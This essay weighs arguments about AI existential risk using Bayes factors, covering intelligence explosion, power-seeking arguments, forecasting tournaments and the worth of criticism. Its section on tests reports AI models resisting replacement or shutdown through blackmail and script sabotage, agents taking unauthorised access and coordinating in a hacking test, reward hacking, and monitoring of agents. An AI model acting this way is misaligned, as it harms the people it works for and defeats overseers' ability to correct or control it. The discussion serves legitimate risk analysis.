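This conclusion is uncertain. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 9 of the 16 points, the recent return was already about 15%. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention an estimate that algorithms as a whole have been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold in their formula to about 7%. If productivity had only doubled, however, the return would be about 4%, below the threshold on either estimate. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

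The case for an intelligence explosion depends heavily on whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the possibility that researchers need computing power for experiments in fixed proportion to their ideas. Self-improvement would then peter out, because even a million machine researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, attempts to estimate how far thinking and computing power can replace each other have so far been inconclusive.

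### What the research measurements favour

Good's argument implied that machines would come to do AI research, and they have begun to. But nearly all the rival views allowed for this too. Hanson expected machines to take over most kinds of work eventually. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected gradual change, argued in 2018 that people would build AI that was mediocre at improving AI before they built AI that was great at it. If believers in an explosion would have put the chance of seeing Anthropic's figures at some point at 90%, and gradualists at 80%, the Bayes factor in favour of an explosion is about 1.1.

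The observations count more heavily against people who thought machines would never do such work. They also count somewhat against the most sudden version of the explosion, in which one project goes from unimpressive to overwhelming within days. Several companies have had partly automated research for many months without such a jump. If a believer in the sudden version would have given this long middle period a 30% chance, and a gradualist 90%, the Bayes factor is 3 against the sudden version. The evidence cannot be much stronger than that, because Bostrom timed his explosion from the point when a machine reaches human level, so a long period of progress before that point is compatible with a sudden explosion after it.

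Sceptics' favourite objection, made in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), is that in sixty years no system had ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human help. This is weaker evidence against Good's argument than it looks. His machine had to surpass people first, so anyone who accepted the argument would not have expected such self-improvement before then. Those sixty years do discredit the dates people predicted. Chalmers noted that Good had predicted the machine by 2000 and that Yudkowsky had once predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he had already abandoned when Chalmers wrote.

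### Why a machine might want power

The argument that advanced AI would seek power does not depend on an intelligence explosion. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described how a sufficiently intelligent robot whose only goal was to win at chess would behave if nobody took special precautions. Even without malice or a fear of death, it would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off, and it would try to acquire money and computing power, break into other machines and copy itself, because these would help it play better chess.

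In 2012 Bostrom generalised the point, arguing that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine would not become kind just by becoming more intelligent. He also argued that a few intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, would help with nearly every final goal. An engineer therefore cannot make a machine safe just by giving it a goal that sounds harmless.

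These arguments concern an ideal agent that pursues a fixed goal as effectively as possible. Someone may accept everything Omohundro wrote about the chess robot and still doubt that companies will build anything like it. Taxi drivers also need fuel and a working car to earn money, but few try to control the fuel supply.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, wrote the most careful version of the case in 2021. He considered AI systems that have advanced skills, make plans and understand their situation. His premises all concern the period up to 2070, and he gave each one a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

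| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some that people use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say over a trillion dollars | 65% | 14% |
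| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Several philosophers and forecasters wrote reviews of his report.

Suppose AI progress since 2021 has made a reader certain of the first two premises, which had a combined probability of 52%. The conclusion then becomes 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9, times as probable, rising from 5.1% to 9.9%.

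The same limit holds for any argument, because becoming certain of a premise that had probability p can multiply the probability of a conclusion by at most 1/p. If a reader in 2019 thought there was a 30% chance that AI would surpass humans this century, and is now sure of it, their probability for the hinge of history claim can rise by a factor of at most 3.3. MacAskill's 0.1% would become 0.33%, still far short of 10%. Most of the remaining rise would have to come from premises that looked improbable in 2019 and turned out to be true, and Carlsmith's first two premises did not look improbable.

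Thorstad criticized the later premises. He argued that without an intelligence explosion, AI systems would gain power slowly, giving people time to notice and rival systems time to compete. Carlsmith relied on ordinary abilities such as hacking, persuasion and making money, but Thorstad thought Carlsmith had not shown how these would together lead to a permanent loss of human control. He pointed out that humanity would probably survive even if someone deliberately used every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible. A machine that steals money or misfires weapons could do terrible harm without causing the permanent loss of control that the fifth premise requires.

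### Misbehaviour in tests and at work

In 2023 Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence for this argument. She found many cases in which a system had followed its instructions literally but not as intended. In one, researchers at OpenAI rewarded a program for hitting targets in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets while its boat caught fire, and scored more than human players who finished the race. But Hadshar found no public example of an AI system that had sought power against its designers' wishes, and she called the evidence concerning but inconclusive.

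Researchers have since produced behaviour much closer to what Omohundro described. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies by having each act as an assistant that read a fictional firm's email. In one version, the assistant learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Two of the models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4, blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The experimenters had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary office. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was in a test (6.5%), so tests may understate what models would do outside them.

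Another experiment shows how hard such behaviour is to interpret. Palisade Research, a non-profit, asked models to solve simple maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they finished. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade instructed o3 to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told the models explicitly that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the sabotage stopped. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more. Palisade later found that several newer models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when told not to.

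Omohundro's argument predicts the sabotage in the first version, because a computer that has shut down solves no problems. The confused-instructions explanation predicts it too, so the sabotage barely favors either explanation over the other (a Bayes factor near 1). The later versions are a better test, because a model that resists shutdown in order to finish its task should resist a clear order to stop about as much as a vague one. Most of the models did not, but some did, so the question remains open.

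Evidence also came from outside the laboratory in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

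This is the most striking support so far for the claim that capable systems will take access nobody gave them when it helps with a task. Omohundro wrote 18 years earlier that such machines would try to break into other machines. The agents also coordinated without permission, which makes it harder to dismiss the event as one system's mistake. The event is strong evidence against the view that AI would stay within its instructions because it had learned from human writing.

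But people who reject the rest of Carlsmith's argument could also have predicted the incident. The boat program had already shown that training for a score produces systems that pursue the score. These agents had been trained in hacking and were taking a hacking test, so any misbehaviour was most likely to be hacking. Suppose someone who accepts the argument about power would have given an event of this kind a 60% chance of happening by now, and someone who thinks AI will only keep cheating at tests would have given it 30%. The Bayes factor is then 2. The fifth premise is about lasting control, which nothing in METR's account suggests the agents wanted.

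Evidence from ordinary work is more reassuring. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked their actions before they were carried out. Mint reports that the monitor examined over a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, which is more than 20,000 actions, though a blocked action may be a harmless slip. A rate this low is what someone would expect if today's training mostly works. However, Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only some of the systems in use to go badly wrong, and a billion decisions a month provide many opportunities for that to happen.

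### Yudkowsky, Soares and the charge of unfalsifiability

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and so do not choose what the systems end up wanting. They compare this to evolution. It rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, but people came to want sweet things and invented sweeteners with no calories. Training would likewise leave a machine with strange desires that only roughly matched what its makers had rewarded. Once it was much more intelligent than people, it would use the world's resources to satisfy those desires, and everyone would die as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that this would happen if anyone built such a machine with anything like current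 methods.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu replied a couple of months later in an essay called "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work, so they have an interest in the answer, just as the book's authors have a reputation that depends on it. They object that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of a theory that data could contradict. Its supporters can say that any bad behaviour in today's models shows the danger is already visible, and that any good behaviour is superficial and will disappear once the machines are powerful enough.

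In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by saying that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, anyone can predict that a beginner will lose to a chess champion, even if they can't predict any of the moves. That is fair, but we are confident about the beginner because champions have beaten beginners in thousands of earlier games, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligent machine. By Hanson's rule, a theory about how training affects a machine's desires should yield predictions about the machines people are training now.

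Suppose a supporter of the book would have given an 80% chance that blackmail would appear by now in tests like Anthropic's, and a sceptic would have given 40%. Seeing it then has a Bayes factor of 2 for the book's thesis, and not seeing it would have had a factor of 20% ÷ 60%, or one third. Anyone who would not have counted a clean record as evidence against the thesis therefore can't count the blackmail as evidence for it. Likewise, sceptics who count every polite answer from a chatbot as evidence of safety can't dismiss every incident as a flaw in the test.

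MacAskill thought the book's arguments were weak too. He objected that it treats imperfect control of an AI's goals as equivalent to catastrophic failure, and that it assumes machines will leap suddenly from manageable to overwhelming, so that people learn nothing useful along the way. If there is such a leap, evidence from weaker systems has a Bayes factor close to 1 whichever way it points, and the book's near-certainty has to rest on the argument alone. But if progress is gradual, as it has been so far, tests on each generation provide evidence about the next and could refute the book's thesis step by step.

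It is hard even to agree on what the theory predicted. In 2023 Barnett pointed out that language models understand ordinary human wishes quite well, and argued that Yudkowsky and others had once expected this to be a very hard problem. They replied that they had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it care. Yudkowsky's writing from the 2000s gives some support to both readings. A reader who cannot tell which prediction he was making has to average over the two, so one of the largest surprises in the recent history of AI gives them a Bayes factor close to 1.

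## What happens when forecasters and the public are given the arguments

Another way to judge an argument's strength is to give it to people and measure how far it moves them. Dividing their odds after hearing the argument by their odds before gives an implied Bayes factor. For example, if a reader moves from thinking a claim is 10% likely to 25%, their odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3, which implies a Bayes factor of 3. This measures how strong people took the argument to be, and they may be wrong about that.

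Researchers have run several experiments of this kind since 2022. In most, participants estimated how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or permanently take away its power, the danger that worries Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares. None covered the hinge of history claim.

### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The experts included AI researchers and people who study synthetic biology or extinction risks in general. Everyone made forecasts, explained them in writing and discussed them online. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuading others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

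The table shows how far apart the two groups were. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The figures for AI compare superforecasters with AI experts. The last column gives the Bayes factor that would move the median superforecaster's figure to the median expert's.

| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Bayes factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
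| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.3 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6.3 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side of the discussion materially changed the other's views. If the superforecasters had been persuaded even to triple their probability of extinction from AI, their median would have risen from 0.38% to about 1.1%.

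The discussion had faults that may partly explain this. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that anyone could settle such complicated questions in comment threads. The experts were also not a neutral sample. Many of the arguments began in the effective altruism movement, and 42% of the experts had been to one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

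The answers also depended on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An employee of the Institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. That is likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of a thousand. No argument in any of these experiments changed a typical person's estimate by nearly as much as the format changed the public's.

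### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), his review of the tournament on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably too little for even a clever person to absorb them. The Institute had already begun a smaller study that partly addressed this objection. In that study, 22 people spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 on AI alone (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

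Half of the participants were sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other half were concerned about AI, and most of these were safety researchers or had studied the subject closely. Many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The sceptics read Karnofsky's posts on the most important century and questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

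They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The implied Bayes factors are:

sceptics: (0.12 ÷ 99.88) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 99.90) = 1.2

concerned: (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (25 ÷ 75) = 0.75

The typical sceptic would have had to multiply their odds by about 330 at the start, and by about 210 at the end, to reach the concerned group's median.

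Even these small shifts are not clearly due to the arguments. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more seemed to raise a forecast but was only correcting a typing error. The sceptics' average forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46% (a factor of 0.85), so the direction of the shift depends on whether one uses the median or the average. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4, which they could have learned from the news without talking to a sceptic. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

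Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the groups continued to disagree. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics and the concerned group each described the other side's view much as that side described it. Participants had at least taken in the other side's arguments, though the researchers acknowledge that a person can summarise an argument without appreciating its force.

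### Where the two groups disagreed

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions about the years up to 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain whatever happened by 2030, at least on the questions considered.

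Over a longer period, the two groups' forecasts were surprisingly close. Both were about 90% sure that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important kinds of thinking. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause severe harm in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being. A Bayes factor of 1.6 would close that gap.

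Much of the dispute was therefore about dates. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. They also thought that killing everyone would be very hard, but this can't fully explain the disagreement, because the sceptics still put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity this century at 1%, and the concerned group put it at 32%. The concerned group reasoned from the fate of other animals, many of which died out after a more intelligent species arrived.

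This matters for the hinge of history claim because, if the danger arrives in 2450, the people of 2450 will have the decisive role. MacAskill had said the arguments needed to show why the decisive time is now rather than a few centuries away. Sceptics who spent 80 hours on the question seem to have found that step the weakest too.

The groups also disagreed about method in a way that resembled MacAskill's original complaint. The concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics distrusted such arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

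### Putting the arguments to the public

AI Impacts, a research project known for surveying AI researchers, tried the arguments on ordinary Americans. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then gave a second estimate.

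In the main poll, 20% of people (about 100) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% did not change it. If the people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the threshold that MacAskill's weak trial just reached. The average estimate was 24% before the arguments, and AI Impacts says it rose by "about 1.3%". The implied Bayes factor is 1.07 if that means 1.3 percentage points, or 1.02 if it means 1.3% of the original figure.

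One of the eleven arguments, included as a control, was only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. People rated it the third most compelling. It did badly at raising their estimates, but two of the real arguments did worse. The least effective argument, which people often use in public, was that many experts are worried. A reader of the post suggested that because this argument mentioned experts who put the risk at about 5%, it may reassure someone who has just said 24%.

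In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Many of those who lowered their estimates still said they found the argument fairly compelling. One participant in the polls rated an argument 4 out of 5 and lowered their estimate from 26% to zero. AI Impacts calls the study small and scrappy, and some of these changes are probably noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, perhaps because they couldn't return the slider to their first answer.

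A more committed audience changed its estimates more. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised objections. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers.

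| Study and group | Before | After | Implied Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration, median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| Adversarial collaboration, median concerned participant | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |
| AI Impacts' main poll, average (if the rise is in points) | 24% | 25.3% | 1.07 |
| Harvard audience, average | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.3 |

All of these are well below the factor of 3 that MacAskill gave his trial. Raising a claim from 0.1% to 10% means multiplying its odds by 111, which would take about 26 independent arguments, each with the sceptics' factor of 1.2.

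Kestin and Soares report a much larger number, a ratio of 3,734 to 1. It compares how well the shift fits the hypothesis that the event tended to push people upwards with how well it fits the hypothesis that they were equally likely to go either way. The ratio is therefore evidence that the audience moved, but it doesn't show whether they were right to.

### What a small shift can mean

The simplest explanation for a small shift in belief is that the argument is weak. If the case for catastrophe from AI justifies a Bayes factor of 1.2, the median sceptic updated by the right amount.

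A small shift can also mean that people had already taken the argument into account. Someone who has read *Superintelligence* and adjusted their beliefs should not adjust them again when a lecturer makes the same case. The Harvard audience fits this pattern. All the groups began with similar estimates, but the average estimate rose by 12 percentage points among people who had heard only a little about the subject and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 among the ten self-described experts, only two of whom changed their answers. Starting from about 50%, those shifts multiply the odds by 1.6, 1.1 and 0.85.

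But newcomers also know fewer objections. They may have moved further because they couldn't think of a reply, and if so, their 1.6 is too high and the experts' small response is closer to the truth. AI Impacts' first poll supports this reading, since the rise disappeared once people saw counterarguments. However, the poll didn't include replies to those counterarguments, which is as one-sided as presenting an argument without objections. A reader proposed adding a response to each counterargument, which would make the test fairer.

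Familiarity with the arguments doesn't explain very well why the sceptics' views changed so little. If Alexander was right that many of them were new to the arguments in 2022, their views should have changed then, but they didn't. They hardly changed in 2023 either, when the sceptics had more time and better opponents.

Stubbornness is then the main alternative to weak arguments as an explanation for the lack of movement. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideal Bayesian reasoners who start with the same prior, and whose current probabilities are common knowledge between them, must have the same probability. This is because the other person's estimate is itself evidence, since someone as careful as you who has studied the question may know something you don't. Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians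 weighing the evidence, but is less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the outcome can't embarrass them. In support, they found that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

Aumann's result requires a shared prior, however, and the two groups didn't have one. People who disagree about how fast the world changes can reason without error and still reach very different forecasts. The sceptics also named evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who starts at 1% and a question about as informative as the best ones in the study. The answer has a 20% chance of being yes, which would raise the sceptic's forecast to 3.4%, while a no would lower it to 0.4%. A yes would have a Bayes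 factor of about 3.5, so even the observations sceptics considered most informative were only about as strong as MacAskill's trial. Now that AI agents have broken into a real company's systems, asking the same sceptics the original question again would be a good test of whether they change their minds as they said they would.

### What a large shift can mean

An argument may change people's beliefs a lot because it is persuasive rather than because it is sound. Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. They compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion contest. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issue, researched it beforehand,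 practised for hours and could earn a £1,000 bonus.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from producing more information, faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. How fast someone types has no bearing on whether a political conclusion is true, but it affected how much people changed their views.

Extra information can be a good reason to change a belief further if it is accurate and relevant, but a persuader chooses which information to present. As with the surgeon's advice, being convinced is strong evidence only if the speaker would seldom convince people of something false. Even a shift from 10% to 90% doesn't show how often the speaker would do that. Finding out would require having the same speaker argue for claims already known to be false. The music argument in AI Impacts' poll was a rough attempt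 at this, and the public had trouble distinguishing it from the other arguments.

The subject of a warning can also affect how people respond. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while warnings about existential risk had the least. This finding is useful to campaigners, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is.

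### Three years later

If we can't judge the arguments by how people react to them, perhaps we can use the forecasters' accuracy to decide whose judgement to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to each actual outcome. The first three rows cover standard tests of AI systems in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

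| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Bayes factor for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four results are far from independent. AI in general advanced faster than people expected, so anyone who expected faster progress would have done better on all four. The true factor in the experts' favor is therefore probably closer to that of a single result than to the product of all four, which is about 65.

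The superforecasters forecast climate technology more accurately than the experts did. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured far less than either group predicted, and the experts' forecast was again further off. The experts seem to have expected faster change in both fields, which made them less accurate on climate technology but more accurate in the other field.

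Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction.

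On most of the tournament's short-range questions, the people most and least worried about AI broadly agreed. A short-range question can be evidence for one view of the far future over another only if the two views predict different answers, so we cannot yet use accuracy on these questions to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust.

The speed of AI progress is a partial exception, because the sceptics' low forecasts for this century depend on slow change. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, 13 years later, but it took only three years. If the sceptics' date of 2450 for AI to displace humans were too late in the same proportion, the right date would be about 2122. That is still after 2100, and a mistake about mathematics contests may not carry over to a question about power, but someone who has been this wrong about speed should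 be less confident in the 2450 date. The experts' median date for the gold medal, 2030, was also too late. In 2026 the Institute reported that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress.

More of the forecasts will resolve in 2030, including most of the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a side's being right about 2030 should count when we judge the risk by 2100. By the participants' own figures, it should count for little, since resolving one of the best questions they found would remove only about a twentieth of their disagreement.

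## How much outside criticism there has been, and what it should count for

We can look for mistakes in an argument without waiting to see how its predictions turn out. If several capable people search for a flaw and find none, readers have more reason to trust the argument. MacAskill complained in 2019 that the arguments for the hinge of history claim had received little criticism, especially from outsiders. How much this lack of criticism matters depends on how good critics are at finding flaws.

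### What surviving criticism is worth

Suppose each critic who studies a seriously flawed argument has a 30% chance of finding the flaw. The chance that five independent critics all miss it is 0.7^5, or 17%, and the chance that twenty miss it is 0.08%. If critics never find fault with a sound argument, then surviving five critics gives a Bayes factor of about 6 in favour of the argument being sound, and surviving twenty gives a factor of about 1,250. With no critics, a flawed argument is as certain to survive as a sound one, so the factor is 1 and the lack of objections is not evidence for or against the argument.

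Criticism helps by lowering an argument's false-positive rate. MacAskill put that rate at about 1 in 100 for the hinge of history claim, which limited the Bayes factor to 100. If a convincing-looking argument for a false claim also had to get past five independent critics, the rate would fall to about 1 in 600. With twenty critics, it would fall to about 1 in 125,000. Raising the claim's probability from 0.1% to 10% takes a Bayes factor of 111, so on this model a few good critics could raise the limit enough that the argument might be sufficient.

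Critics also object to sound arguments. If each critic has a 10% chance of persuading readers that a sound argument is flawed, and a 30% chance when the argument really is flawed, then surviving five critics multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by only 3.5, and surviving twenty multiplies them by about 150. One persuasive objection divides those odds by three, and it takes four or five reviews without one to make up for it. In philosophy, almost every argument attracts objections, so the mere existence of an objection is weaker evidence than that, and readers have to judge whether it is right.

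### Mistakes that every critic misses

The figure of 30% is roughly the share of major errors that reviewers for medical journals find. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the *British Medical Journal* to different kinds of training, or to none, and tested them on three papers with deliberate mistakes. Each paper contained nine major errors, and reviewers found between 2.58 and 3.0 of them on average, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter found one or none. Training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

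Those reviewers knew what a trial report should contain and where mistakes usually occur. Nobody has a similar checklist for arguments about the next million years, so 30% may be too high for those arguments.

The average also hides that some errors are much harder to find than others. Reviewers noticed biased randomisation most often and were especially poor at spotting mistakes about a study's context. Suppose each critic has a 55% chance of finding any given flaw in the easier half of serious flaws, and a 5% chance for the harder half. The average is still 30%, but surviving twenty critics now lowers the odds of a serious flaw by a factor of about 6 instead of 1,250, because a hard flaw has about a 36% chance of getting past all twenty.

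Shared assumptions have a similar effect. The table gives the Bayes factor for soundness if there is some chance that a flaw lies in an assumption all the critics hold and so would not question.

| Critics who find no flaw | No shared blind spot | 5% chance of a shared blind spot | 20% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1,250 | 20 | 5.0 |
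| 50 | 56 million | 20 | 5.0 |

After twenty people with the same blind spot have reviewed an argument, thirty more who share it would add almost nothing. One critic without that blind spot would help more than all thirty.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should hear the other side's case from someone who believes it and will defend it in earnest, not only from their own teachers. The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and that people who all share the same assumptions seldom notice they are making them. She therefore tied the objectivity of science to criticism from people with different points of view. For that criticism to do any good, she thought, there must be recognised places to publish it, critics and defenders must share some standards,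 and the community must change its beliefs in response.

### Why critics stay silent

Experts may say nothing about an argument because they have never looked at it. That silence has a Bayes factor of 1.

They may also have read it and decided that it did not deserve a reply. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, says that the machine-learning researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun had not engaged with the arguments about AI in detail because they found them obviously wrong, said so and moved on. If such researchers would ignore a bad argument 80% of the time and a good one 40% of the time, their silence halves the odds that the argument is good. But this holds only if they studied the argument first, since a dismissal based on a one-sentence summary is almost no evidence about its quality.

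A third possibility is that critics found a flaw but had little to gain by publishing it. A philosopher who spends a year refuting an argument that colleagues already consider absurd may get little credit for it from a hiring committee. If almost nobody would write a reply, whether the argument was good or bad, the absence of replies again gives a factor of about 1.

The people who write about an argument are a biased sample of those who have examined it. Those who find the case for AI risk convincing may devote their careers to it, while those who don't usually work on something else. Over time, believers would write most of the specialist literature even if most people who examined the case rejected it.

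The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues that knowing there is relevant evidence you haven't seen can undermine a belief, as it would for a juror who learned that the court had heard a week of testimony while she was away. That applies to a reader who has seen only the believers' side of the AI debate. It applies less clearly to criticism nobody has written yet. Suppose a reader is 60% confident that an argument is sound and expects one more critic, who has a 30% chance of finding a flaw if there is one and no chance of a false alarm. There is a 12% chance that the critic will find a flaw, reducing the reader's confidence to zero, and an 88% chance that the critic will find nothing, raising it to 68%. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes still average 60%. Expecting more criticism is therefore no reason to lower the estimate now, although it is a reason not to do anything irreversible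 based on it.

### When nobody can think of an alternative

Physicists face a similar problem with theories they cannot yet test. String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, makes its distinctive predictions at energies far beyond any accelerator. Some physicists have still had considerable confidence in it, partly because many capable people have looked for another theory that does the same job and have not found one. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved in *The No Alternatives Argument* that such a failure can be evidence for the existing theory.

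The failed search is evidence about how many rival theories exist. If there are few, scientists are more likely to have chosen a theory whose predictions are right, and they are also more likely to search for a rival without success. For the simplest case, in which there are either few rivals or many, the proof comes down to one line:

P(theory right and no rival found) − P(theory right) × P(no rival found) = P(few) × P(many) × (t₁ − t₂) × (f₁ − f₂)

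t₁ is the chance that the theory is right if it has few rivals, and t₂ is the chance that it is right if it has many. f₁ and f₂ are the chances that the search fails in those two cases. If t₁ is greater than t₂ and f₁ is greater than f₂, the right-hand side is positive, so the failed search makes the theory more probable. If people searched so little that they would have found nothing in either case, f₁ equals f₂ and the theory gains no support.

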